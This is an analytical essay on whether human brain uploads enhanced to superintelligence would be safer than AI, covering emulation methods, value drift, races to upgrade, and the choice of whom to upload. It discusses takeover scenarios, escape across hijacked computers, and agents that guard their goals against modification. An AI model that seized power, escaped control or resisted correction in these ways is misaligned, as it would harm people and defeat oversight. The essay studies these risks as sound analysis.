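# Risks from uploaded human minds enhanced to superintelligence

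## What an enhanced upload is and why its safety is disputed

An upload is a computer copy of a particular human mind. To make one, researchers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, then build and run a software model that behaves as the brain would have. This proposed technique is called whole brain emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, no existing brain model, even of a worm or a fly, has all the components that an emulation needs.

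If it worked, the copy would be software, and whoever controlled it could speed up, duplicate, extend or alter it. An enhanced upload is one that exceeds the human range in speed, number of copies, memory or mental design. Enough enhancement would produce a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether such a mind would be safer or more dangerous than an artificial intelligence of equal power.

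### From a brain to a running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), is still the standard description of the technique. It divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each section, usually with an electron microscope (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

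Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another), sorts the cells by type and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves. The results go into a database. A mathematical model of neural activity then determines how the network's state changes from moment to moment.

Simulation means running those rules. The brain model also has to send motor signals to a virtual or robotic body and receive sensory signals from an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people cut off from sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, and an upload without a body or environment would presumably develop them too.

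This method does not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a complete inventory of the parts and the local rules should be enough, provided there is some level of detail below which the modeller can safely simplify. If there is no such level, they accept that emulation fails. A team could therefore run a particular person without knowing which features of the network made her patient or ambitious. They would have complete access to her mind but understand little of it, which becomes a problem once somebody tries to improve it.

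An emulation also differs from an imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Some writers use "upload" for both cases, but the case for trusting an upload depends on it having the person's inner workings, so it does not extend to an imitation.

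### What the copy would inherit

Sandberg and Bostrom count a copy of an individual as successful if its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and if it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. They don't list character or motives, but the copy would need those too, since a copy that behaves as the original would must want roughly what the original wanted. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), expects an emulation to have the same basic values as its human source, including their imperfections, which would mean that vanity, prejudice and a bad temper are copied along with kindness.

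The copy might also be slightly wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model probably has to include all the chemicals that modulate neural activity, because these affect mood, learning and perception, and in 2008 scientists had not identified them all. An upload that modeled them incorrectly could have the original person's memories but a different temperament.

The risks do not depend on whether the upload is the same person as the original. A mind that can outthink every government is equally dangerous whether the original person counts as having survived the scan or died in it. Whether the upload is conscious is a separate question. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that a working emulation need not be conscious unless one already holds that consciousness depends on function alone. Consciousness matters here only for the suffering that uploads might undergo,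 not for what they might do to others.

### Four kinds of enhancement

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) groups the advantages a mind could gain from running on a computer into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and escape from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. For uploads, it is more useful to group them by what the enhancer changes: the mind's speed, the number of copies, the equipment around the mind or the mind itself.

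An upload running at twice human speed would experience two seconds for each of ours. Sotala notes that even a 10% speed advantage would give it more than an extra month every year. Chalmers argues that a mind that runs faster, with no other change, is no more intelligent than before. But fast minds could design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose their speed doubles after every two years of their own working time. In calendar time the doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, a series that adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite, and Sotala notes that the time needed to build the machines would also slow it.

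According to Sotala, raising and training a productive human worker takes two or three decades, whereas a copy of an upload needs only hardware to run on. Kent adds that copying one scanned brain many times should be cheaper than scanning many different brains. A population of uploads could therefore consist of many copies of a few people, and it would matter a great deal who those people were. Copies might also co-operate unusually well, because an upload that accepted its own deletion as long as other copies lived on could make large sacrifices for the group. Sotala calls such a group a superorganism.

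At least one of the advantages on Sotala's list is weaker for uploads. He estimates that a digital mind could spread 12,000 copies of itself across hijacked personal computers, assuming each copy needs only 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. For running an upload in real time, he quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. At the bottom of that range, the same hijacked machines would run a single upload at about an eighth of human speed. On these figures, an upload could not spread far this way, though an AI that needs much less computation might escape.

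Adding memory or tools, such as databases, calculators and direct links to other software, lets a mind hold more at once. Extra processors do not always increase speed, because some steps have to wait for others. If 95% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it only about 20 times faster than one. Sotala suggests that the surplus capacity might work like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought and keep more considerations in view. He notes that brain size correlates with intelligence within and across species, which is suggestive but is little evidence of what adding capacity to an adult brain would do.

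Redesigning the mind means changing the simulated neural network. An upload could mimic the effects of drugs or neurosurgery on its own simulated neurons, remove boredom and fatigue, or acquire a new faculty, such as a sense for computer code comparable to our sense of sight. Since the brain may still be poorly understood when uploading arrives, Sotala expects this to be harder for uploads than for AI, which engineers can build to be easy to modify. The obvious workaround is to make thousands of copies, alter each one differently, test them all at length and delete the failures. This might well work, but it treats thousands of minds as disposable and catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

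### A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed

Speed and copying multiply. Take 1,000 copies of one upload, each running at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year each copy lives through 100 years, so together they do

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of thinking.

A research institute with a staff of 1,000 would need a century to do the same amount of work. At 100 times human speed, each copy gets through a forty-year career in under five months. If a human colleague takes a minute to answer a question, the copy experiences a wait of an hour and forty minutes.

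The figure overstates what the copies could achieve. Crops and clinical trials take just as long however quickly the researcher thinks. A thousand copies of one person also start with the same training and blind spots, so they are poor at catching one another's mistakes. The group would also need a huge amount of computing power, between 10²³ and 10³⁰ operations per second if Sandberg and Bostrom's range is right and the computation required rises in proportion to speed. Still, even a small fraction of 100,000 person-years of work would give a group with a single set of motives a new kind of power.

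### How enhancement reaches motives

Only redesign changes an upload's motives directly. Running a mind faster speeds up all its processes together, copying leaves each copy as the original was, and a tool remains separate from the mind that uses it. But anyone who edits the network can change what the mind wants, on purpose or by accident. In Sotala's example, an upload tries to relieve its distress about dying friends by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. It may then no longer want to repair the damage, because nothing seems wrong to it.

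Speed, copies and tools can still change an upload's motives through experience. An upload must be able to learn to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, and a mind that learns is changed by its experiences. In the example above, each copy lives a century in a single year, with little company except other copies of itself. No human has experienced anything like this. Chalmers thinks that basic values would probably persist while others changed with circumstances. In his example, an emulation that values its own survival, as its source did, may come to put emulations ahead of other people. He expects such differences to grow when there are many copies of one person.

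Copying can also shift the motives of a population without changing anybody in it. Sotala reports an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that employers would copy whichever mind accepted the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that type. After some rounds of this, the typical upload could want quite different things than the first people scanned did. A change in what a mind fundamentally cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed is called value drift.

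### The terms of the comparison

This report compares uploads with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning minds that engineers design or train rather than copy from a particular brain. The diary model is an AI by this definition, however human it sounds. Chalmers defines AI differently and counts emulations as "human-based AI".

Alignment is the degree to which a powerful mind pursues what is good for the people it affects. Much of the dispute depends on this definition's focus on other people. In *3. Uploading*, part of a series of online essays on AI and ethics, Dearnaley (2023) describes a fully aligned agent as one that has no self-interested desires and wants to survive only to go on helping. Even a devoted parent falls short of that standard, so a mind can have thoroughly human values and still be badly aligned.

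An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sotala mentions extinction as one possible outcome if digital minds gain power before people can prepare. An ageless ruler whom nobody could remove would also be an existential risk, even if he killed no one. Uploads might also lower existential risk. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the possibility that fast minds would cope better than we do with climate change and nuclear weapons.

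A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Such suffering and extinction can occur separately, since a lifeless planet contains no suffering, while a computer running many minds might contain a great deal. If uploads are conscious, the multiplication described above applies to their suffering as well as their thinking.

### The dispute

Both sides agree that an upload begins with human values. Chalmers sees this as a safeguard. He argues that a world shaped by emulated or enhanced humans would broadly conform to human values, with faults that we at least understand, and that the risks may be smaller than with an AI whose values somebody had to specify or train. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished upload would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" in a sense, and worth its considerable risks given the threat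 from AI. Dearnaley sees human values as a danger, since Stalin had them too. He argues that laws and locks exist because people do not reliably serve one another's interests, and that an enhanced upload would have human appetites without the human limits that let others restrain it. If uploading comes before aligned AI, he considers it more dangerous than AI without uploading. The two sides disagree partly because the first compares an upload with an AI that might care nothing for people, while Dearnaley compares it with the selfless agent that alignment researchers hope to build.

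No upload exists to examine, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it consists of arguments like those just described, and some is formal reasoning about whether an agent can rewrite itself and keep its goals. Studies of people show how values respond to brain changes, intelligence and power, but only within the human range. Writers on suffering risks work through scenarios. Emulation experiments, so far mostly on small animals, help researchers judge whether and when uploads could exist. Researchers can already observe AI in operation, unlike uploads. Strategic analysis addresses whether to develop AI quickly or enhance humans first, a choice that has to be made before anyone knows how an upload would behave.

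## Arguments that an enhanced upload is safer, or more dangerous, than an AI

The case for preferring uploads starts from what each kind of mind is like before anybody enhances it. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An upload begins with the compassion, conscience and concepts of the person it copies.
2. An AI begins with none of these. Its makers have to specify its goals or train them in, and they may get them wrong.
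3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a disaster for everyone else.
4. Enhancement leaves an upload's values roughly as they were.

Therefore an enhanced upload is safer than an AI of equal power.

Chalmers gives reasons for the second and third premises. Engineers who program an AI directly might write its goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the AI should want it. If the AI learns instead, they control only its starting state, how it learns and what they reward. Either way they can leave something out, and Chalmers thinks a single omission could be disastrous. He does not expect humans to survive in the long run if an AI values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. An upload would already have the values of the person copied, including many that engineers would not think to list.

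Sharing our concepts would do less to make an upload safe than having a conscience would. Chalmers worries about an AI that satisfies our values by changing them. Most people would see at once that this is cheating, but an AI might see it too and not care.

Some supporters of uploading add that emulation is close to all-or-nothing. A company in a hurry can release a capable AI before getting its goals right, whereas an emulation that works at all should have motives close to the original's. This argument depends on what counts as working. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that researchers partly understand what happens inside a neuron within a second, but know little about processes that take longer than five seconds, and that thinking depends on these slower processes. An emulation with accurate fast processes and faulty slow ones might hold a sensible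 conversation at first but become a different person within days.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and Chalmers does not grant it. He warns that even if we approve of the first system's values, they may not last until superintelligence. In a crisis, for instance, somebody might have to create a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. He recommends the human route mainly on grounds of human self-interest. He thinks the moral choice could go either way, since somebody might prefer creating an objectively better species to extending ours.

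### Reading, bargaining with and editing an upload

A second reason to expect uploads to be safer than AIs is that people have long practice at judging one another's honesty and working out what others will accept in exchange for co-operation. Those skills should carry over to an upload, but they might be useless with an AI whose goals resemble nothing human. This argument is strongest at the start, while the upload is still much like us.

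The argument that an upload is safer than an AI is weaker once the upload has been enhanced. A much faster upload can plan at length while the person it is talking to thinks for a minute, and it may have copies to consult. It also knows from its own experience how people get talked into things. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley asks what many humans would do with superhuman powers of persuasion over everyone else, and expects the result to be bad even if they meant to use those powers only for good.

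Bargaining also requires us to have something the upload wants. At first we do, because we own the computers it runs on. A reader of Dearnaley's essay remarks that we could power down troublesome uploads or copy them less often. This works only until the upload earns or seizes its own hardware. It works equally well on an AI, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Another reader proposes going further and editing, monitoring and controlling an uploaded human if work on AI alignment stalls. The reader argues that neuroscientists already know a good deal about brains and, with full power to read and rewrite an emulation, could make it far better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader calls the idea dystopian and would accept it only to save humanity.

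Besides being cruel, the proposal could undermine the argument for trusting an upload, which was that it came with a conscience and some goodwill towards us. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent slavery or second-class status as much as anybody would, so the treatment would give a potentially very powerful person a serious grievance. The engineers could try to edit out the resentment, but they would then be relying on their own ability to install the right motives in a network they only partly understand, which is the difficulty with AI that uploading was supposed to avoid.

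### Why human desires are not enough

Dearnaley's case for danger starts from the difference between having human desires and caring about the desires of other humans. People call the second thing love, he observes, and it is unusual enough to need its own name. The rest of the argument follows from there:

1. Human desires do not make a person aligned with other people.
2. Law makes unaligned people behave tolerably, but only while their powers are similar.
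3. Uploads could upgrade themselves beyond the reach of law, and rivals would race to do so.
4. The winner would dominate everyone else, including the other uploads.

Therefore uploading without an aligned AI is more dangerous than AI without uploading.

Dearnaley is right about the first premise, but he concedes a point to the other side. He says that people, apart from the few percent who are psychopaths, have a working conscience and a sense of fairness, so they are less badly misaligned than an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips.

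Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) are as worried about people as about machines. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, they propose that making a general AI safe could reduce to making one particular human safe, which they call the Safe Human Problem. In both cases, someone has to control an agent of at least human intelligence that can act on the world. Societies have tried to make people safe for millennia through law, religion, education, punishment and love, but people still steal, cheat and kill, usually in proportion to what they can get away with.

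This shows less about AI than about uploads. In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means that a solution to B would also solve A. If nobody can solve B, A may still be solvable another way, so an AI might turn out easier to make safe than a person. The record of failure at making people safe applies directly to an upload, because an upload is a person. The only difference is that its keepers could edit it, with the difficulties just described.

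Dearnaley gives a rough threshold for the second premise. He sees no practical way for minds whose IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three to share a society without the smartest exploiting the rest, unless a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload enforces the law. These figures are hard to take literally, because IQ ranks people against one another, a score of 1,000 has no agreed meaning, and the IQs of two living people can already differ by a factor of two.

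Law can work among people of unequal strength. A bodyguard is much stronger than a pensioner, but the law still protects the pensioner because the state is stronger than the bodyguard. This requires only that everyone else, acting together, can overpower any single member of society. On this version of the premise, society could tolerate large differences in power between individuals, but not an upload more powerful than everyone else combined.

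Copying makes that easier to reach. Dearnaley would have all the copies of a person share one vote and one set of rights. This seems fair and would stop anybody from winning elections by copying themselves, but a thousand copies could still do the work, or the fighting, of a thousand people.

### The race to upgrade

Dearnaley imagines that you upload early and raise your IQ to 1,000, but then somebody with Stalin's morals reaches 10,000. Without an aligned AI to protect you, you have lost. He thinks most people would be in trouble even if the winner were one of the less ethical technology billionaires. Each upload therefore has a reason to upgrade quickly, even if it would rather not, and any that stop to test each change fall behind.

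A race like this needs several uploads that are free to alter themselves, and upgrades fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that people could have an emulated brain without knowing how to make it smarter, which is a reason to doubt that upgrades would come that fast. If they take years of trial and error, rivals and governments have time to notice a leader and respond. But running uploads faster or making more copies doesn't require that knowledge, so a race to buy computers could begin straight away.

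Dearnaley argues that uploads would not lose interest in ruling just because they could have as many virtual palaces and servants as they liked at almost no cost. People also want security, the admiration of their peers, obedience, and good things for relatives who still live in the physical world. Dictators who already own palaces almost never retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to step down safely.

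Survival, money and control are useful for nearly any goal, so AI researchers expect AIs with very different goals to seek all of them, a tendency called instrumental convergence. *a minor point about instrumental convergence that i would* suggests that a superintelligence that began as a brain emulation would have no particular reason to develop these drives. Perhaps someone content with a garden would stay content after being uploaded and sped up. But Dearnaley lists power and security among ordinary human wants, so an upload could seek them without first working out that they are useful for its other goals.

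He proposes forbidding most digital advantages, perhaps with exceptions for harmless ones such as backups, or attaching conditions to them. An upload that wanted more capability might have to give up mental privacy, accept changes that made it better aligned, or live under the supervision of an aligned superintelligence. Because the last condition requires an aligned AI, he says that aligning AI is the only solution to the uploading problem, rather than the reverse. If governments could enforce a simple ban on enhancement, the danger would mostly disappear, since an upload running as a single copy at human speed has little more power than the original person had.

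That leaves his conclusion, which compares two probabilities. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an unaligned superintelligent AI always ends in catastrophe and an aligned one never does. If engineers have a chance *p* of aligning it, the risk from AI is 1 − *p*. Call the risk from uploading without aligned AI *q*. Dearnaley's ranking is correct when

*q* > 1 − *p*.

Someone who gives engineers a 60% chance of aligning an AI should agree with Dearnaley if the probability that uploads end in catastrophe, *q*, is above 40%. If the engineers' chance is only 10%, *q* has to be above 90%. Dearnaley describes alignment as very hard, so he needs a high *q*, and his argument supports that only if a decisive lead is likely and whoever gains it is likely to abuse it.

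The sum also counts all catastrophes as equally bad. A tyrant would probably leave people alive to rule over them, and most of us would prefer that to extinction, unless the tyrant was cruel enough to make survival worse.

### Upgrading a scanned human

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to doubt uploads for different reasons. In a 2008 book chapter, he imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather scan individual humans, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent. He asks whether this is possible before asking whether it is desirable, so that nobody gets attached to an option that does not exist.

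He considers it possible but very unlikely to happen first. A sufficiently good scan would probably need molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that manipulate matter at the scale of molecules, and the same machines could build computers far more powerful than a brain. Researchers would also have spent years studying detailed images of neural circuits before anyone could run one, and he argues that by then they would know enough to build an AI. He compares the plan to enlarging a living bird in stages until it is as big and fast as a 747, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable, when it would be easier to build the aeroplane from scratch.

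Yudkowsky's chapter argues that the further an enhancer moves a human mind from its natural design, the greater the risk of madness. Evolution fitted each component of the brain to work with the others within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. Yudkowsky counts an insane mind well above human intelligence as a global catastrophic risk, and the first question he raises about an evil augmented human is whether it could build a self-improving AI.

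This is a good argument against redesigning an upload but a poor one against running it faster or copying it, because neither changes the design. Sotala's method of testing many altered copies would detect madness that appears during the test, but not a delusion that takes a subjective century to form.

Yudkowsky argues that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity behind what we call a good decision. An AI, however, can be designed for stable self-improvement, with safety margins that natural selection never gave the brain. He is not strongly confident that a reliably benevolent AI would be easier to achieve than human augmentation, or safer. He says he might change jobs if someone found a technique for augmenting people that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

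The advantage Yudkowsky gives to AI applies only to an AI designed in that way. Chalmers, writing two years later, thought it optimistic to expect that humanity's first superhuman AI would come with proofs of its good values. The companies that build today's leading systems train them, and cannot write down or inspect their goals as Yudkowsky hoped. Comparing a nice human with a trained AI therefore favours the human more than Yudkowsky's comparison did.

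In *>H*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) weighed the possibility that how a superintelligence began still affects it at a late stage against the danger of an early superhuman mind running amok. If all sufficiently advanced minds end up wanting much the same things, starting from a kind human makes no difference in the long run, and only the early stage is worth arguing about. Uploads did not worry him at the time because he thought only a superhuman mind could invent uploading.

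### Accidents over millions of subjective years

Some people who want an indefinite moratorium on all superintelligence agree that uploads would probably be safer than AI, but argue that even a kind and sane upload might destroy us by mistake. Even the most intelligent and careful humans make mistakes, and an upload with the power to rearrange the solar system could make one that nobody can reverse. At a million times human speed, it would live through millions of subjective years in a few calendar years, so they conclude that it would eventually make such a mistake.

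In one scenario, an enhanced upload accidentally causes harm when its physics experiment goes wrong. In another, it deliberately merges everybody into a single mind because its projections show that this would be for the best. To an upload running at a million times human speed, a word that takes one second to say would seem to last eleven and a half days, so the upload might stop asking people what they think. It would then do what it believes is right before anyone who disagrees could object.

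The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal mistake in one subjective year, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through *N* years without one is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the risk is one in a million per year, the chance of surviving a million years is about 37%. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would accumulate a million person-years in a decade.

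However, the risk might not stay constant. A mind that becomes more intelligent should get better at foreseeing consequences, and it has plenty of time to check its plans. If the yearly risk is 0.1% for the first century and halves every century after that, the upload has about an 82% chance of never making a fatal mistake, however long it lives. The risk could also rise, because new powers bring new ways to go wrong. Nobody has evidence about which would happen. Counting years is also a crude measure, because an upload might spend most of them thinking about things that endanger no one.

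Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, think it highly probable that an upload, since it cannot die, will at some point turn malicious. Similarly, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker hold that every security system eventually fails, and that a single failure with a superintelligence may leave no chance to recover. Both claims depend on the yearly chance of failure staying well above zero, which is less obvious for a person's character than for a security system.

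An aligned AI with the same powers could make the same mistakes, so the accident argument mainly counts against giving any mind that much power. It counts against uploads in particular only if humans are more error-prone than a mind built to be careful.

### Replacement by minds that feel nothing

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warns in Scientific American that even peaceful, competent and rational uploads could outcompete and replace biological humans. Conscious experience is what makes life worth living, and uploads might not have any, in which case nobody would enjoy their civilisation even if it flourished.

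In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes an economy run by uploads, with some biological humans living at the margins on income from investments in upload companies. Baum, responding to the book, finds this too optimistic. He expects uploads that clever to find a way to take that income too, after which humans would need charity to survive. Hanson also pictures the uploads crowded into a few giant cities. Baum points out that a few large bombs could then kill all of them, so even uploads that deserved to succeed humanity might not last.

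Whether uploads would be conscious is an open question. Baum acknowledges that they should be if consciousness arises from the way parts of the brain interact, as some theories hold. Chalmers goes further and argues that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, also duplicates the important inner aspects of the mind. Baum replies that the science is unsettled. Since replacement would be permanent, even a modest chance of error is a serious drawback. He adds that even conscious uploads might have different emotions from ours, possibly worse ones.

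The worry that our replacements might feel nothing applies to both AIs and uploads, but it is stronger for AIs, which would not even share the brain's organisation. However, people may be more willing to be replaced by uploads, because an upload would remember its childhood and insist that it was conscious. An emulation that behaves as the original did will insist on this whether or not it feels anything, so its claim does not settle whether it is conscious.

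### Whom to upload first

If an upload's safety depends on whose mind it is, choosing the right person might answer many of the arguments that uploads are dangerous. Feygin and colleagues ask who that person should be. They believe that superintelligence would inevitably follow from the first emulation, and they compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. The first upload would have a head start, but "inevitably" is too strong, because somebody would still have to supply faster hardware or modify the emulation.

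Feygin and colleagues draw on earlier selection processes to decide who should be uploaded. They reject a popular election because a president works under checks and balances that an upload would not. They prefer the qualities sought in a Supreme Court justice, such as impartiality, empathy and wisdom, and add that the candidate should be a competent researcher. Following NASA's early astronaut programmes, they would accept only volunteers, set age limits (they suggest 21 to 65) and require a long training period, which would let the team get to know each candidate and give the candidate time to withdraw. The Human Genome Project barred its own laboratory staff from donating DNA, partly because they might feel pressure to do so. Feygin and colleagues would bar everyone who works on the emulation, along with their families. This rule would also stop the people who control the machine from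 putting themselves into it, a benefit the paper does not mention.

Their psychological criteria are less convincing. They want someone who is passive, averse to conflict and strongly interested in relationships. They also want someone who has been happy for a long time, and they cite research linking happiness to three values: achievement, stimulation and self-direction. So they would look for a person who holds those values and has little attachment to tradition or power, and they add benevolence and concern for the welfare of all. It is hard to see how one candidate could be both passive and driven. Happiness is also a doubtful guide to safety. Some of the research they cite links conformity, which they define as restraint from actions likely to upset or harm others, to lower happiness, so a panel that selected for happiness could end up selecting against self-restraint.

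Screening should work best for traits that psychologists can already recognise. Suppose that 3% of candidates are psychopaths, and that a test correctly rejects 90% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. About one in 290 of those who pass would be a psychopath. That is a large improvement on 3%, but still uncomfortably high for a choice this important.

The most important trait in a candidate for uploading is how they would behave with power that nobody could take away, and no examiner has seen any candidate in that position. Experiments on power give people only small amounts of it. Any screen will do badly when the fault is common and the test is weak. As an invented example, suppose half of all candidates would abuse absolute power, and a test based on ordinary behaviour catches 60% of them while wrongly rejecting 40% of the rest. Then 40% of those who pass would still abuse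 it.

Because informed consent requires volunteers, candidates also select themselves, and the people most eager to become ageless and superhuman may be the ones a selection panel should fear. An ambitious candidate can work out what the panel wants to see. The training period could leave a riskier group of candidates, because those who withdraw after thinking hard about the responsibility may have been the safest choices. The panel also cannot test for errors in the emulation or for the effects of later modifications on the mind it chose.

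One response is to upload many different people at once and let them restrain each other. Among a thousand who passed the first test above, we should expect three or four psychopaths, and the others could probably contain them if all had similar powers. This fits Dearnaley's view that law works among near-equals, but it fails, as he describes, if one upload upgrades ahead of the rest. It also protects the uploads better than it protects us. Chalmers points out that emulations may come to value emulations above other people, so the uploads might keep the peace among themselves and still agree to take our property.

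Every version of the plan assumes that someone can choose who is uploaded. Feygin and colleagues want the global community to decide. But a government or company that developed uploading first and in secret could bypass the panel and upload its own leader.

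## Theory: whether human values would survive self-modification

Even if a panel chose the ideal person to upload, it would know her values only at the time of the scan. The case for trusting her depends on those values surviving every later enhancement. An influential argument for expecting them to survive works well for a certain kind of AI but poorly for people. It holds that a mind that can rewrite itself has good reason to keep its goals unchanged.

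### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). An agent that can change itself has to decide which changes to make, and it decides by its present goals. Suppose it now wants U and could edit itself to want V instead. It compares two quantities:

- how much U it expects if its future self pursues U
- how much U it expects if its future self pursues V

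An agent that values U refuses an edit that would make it pursue V instead, because its future self would usually produce less U. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would work against what it had wanted before, so it has reason to guard against such changes.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) formalises the argument that an agent will preserve its goals and finds that it needs two conditions. The agent must foresee how a change to itself would alter its later behaviour, and it must judge that behaviour by its present goals. Suppose an upload wants to cure patients and could edit herself to want only to sort pebbles. If she meets both conditions, she sees that the edit would mean fewer cures and rejects it. If she instead judges the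 future by the goals she would have then, she favours the edit because she would sort pebbles perfectly. If she fails to foresee that she would stop seeing patients, she sees no harm in the edit, and a small reward would be enough to make her accept it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent foresees how modifying itself would change what it wants, and judges the results by its current goals, every best course of action in effect leaves those goals alone. Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showed only that leaving them alone is among the best options. People often fail both conditions. A man who tries heroin may not foresee how it will change what he wants, and someone tempted by a life of drugged contentment may be counting pleasures that his present self does not respect.

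Omohundro admits some exceptions. He thinks most, such as a goal that refers to itself, are too odd to matter, but one could matter among rival uploads. An agent under threat may gain by making itself vengeful and letting its enemies see the change, because they will then be afraid to harm it. Haggstrom (2020), working with the economist James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, imagined an AI that gives itself an enormous aversion to giving in to blackmail and makes sure that potential blackmailers know. An upload could give itself a desire for revenge for the same reason. By Omohundro's argument, it would then protect that desire, even after its rivals had gone.

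The argument applies to whatever values a mind currently has, so an upload whose values had already drifted would defend the new ones as firmly as it once defended the old ones.

### Why the argument fits people poorly

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary AI whose programmers stored its goal of making as many paperclips as possible in one slot in its software. Engineers could make this AI far more intelligent and check that the slot still held the same goal. A brain has no such slot, since beliefs, habits, feelings and values are mixed up in the same network, and brain injuries can change what people care about as well as how well they think. An upload who wanted to lock her values before an upgrade would not know which connections to lock, and an edit to sharpen her memory might dull her sympathy.

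Human values are also inconsistent, and a mind that improves itself has reason to make them consistent. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever without being any better off, and a trader could make money from every trip. Dropping any one of the three preferences would remove the inconsistency, but each choice leaves a different favourite city.

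Moral inconsistencies have the same structure. One of Carlsmith's characters believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs. He will probably give away most of his money if he decides that buying the suit is wrong, but if he decides instead that letting the child drown is acceptable, he will be willing to let children drown. The goal-preservation argument can't determine which belief he should give up, because it applies only to an agent that already has one consistent set of goals to judge by.

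An upload's values could drift even if she never edited her own mind, because ordinary experience also changes people. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, a program that learns does not count as modifying itself, because it follows one fixed rule for turning its history into actions. Similarly, a bereavement can change a person's priorities while her brain keeps following its usual rules.

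An agent may also try to keep its goals and fail. The theorems apply to changes that an agent chooses with a fair idea of their effects. An upload whose brain nobody fully understands, including her, would often be wrong about what a change to it would do.

Human values can drift in at least four ways: errors in copying or editing, small steps that each bring some benefit, selection among copies, and reflection that leads a mind to value something else. Errors are the easiest to quantify.

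### Errors over many upgrades

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so making a second copy of an upload should rarely do any harm. The risk is greater when engineers convert the emulation to new hardware, simplify it so that it runs faster, or edit the network. Suppose that each upgrade preserves a certain value, such as concern for strangers, with probability *p*, and that the upgrades succeed or fail independently. The chance that the value survives *n* upgrades is

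*p*^*n*.

If a value has a 99% chance of surviving each upgrade, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 upgrades, so it would probably be lost. With a 99.9% chance per upgrade, its chance of surviving all 100 is about 90%. For a 90% chance over 1,000 upgrades, the chance per upgrade has to be about 99.99%. A person also has more than one value worth keeping. If five values each have a 99.9% chance of surviving each upgrade and fail independently, the chance that all five survive 100 upgrades is only about 61%.

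Real upgrades would not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It would be higher if all the upgrades relied on one method that was either sound or unsound. If half of all methods never damage the value and the other half damage it in 2% of upgrades, the average upgrade is still 99% safe, but the value's chance of surviving 100 upgrades rises from 37% to about 57%, because an upload with a sound method never loses it. Early successes would then be evidence that later upgrades will go well. An upload might also notice that something was missing and repair it, which the formula does not allow for.

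The figure would be lower if a weakened value were easier to damage again. An upload who has come to care slightly less about strangers may take slightly less care to protect that concern during the next upgrade. If this raises the risk per upgrade from 1% to 2% after the fiftieth, the chance that the value survives all 100 falls to about 22%.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows how someone could willingly give up a value a little at a time. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses for the reason Omohundro gives: the present Gandhi does not want people to die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could perhaps save lives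 by giving the money to charity. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

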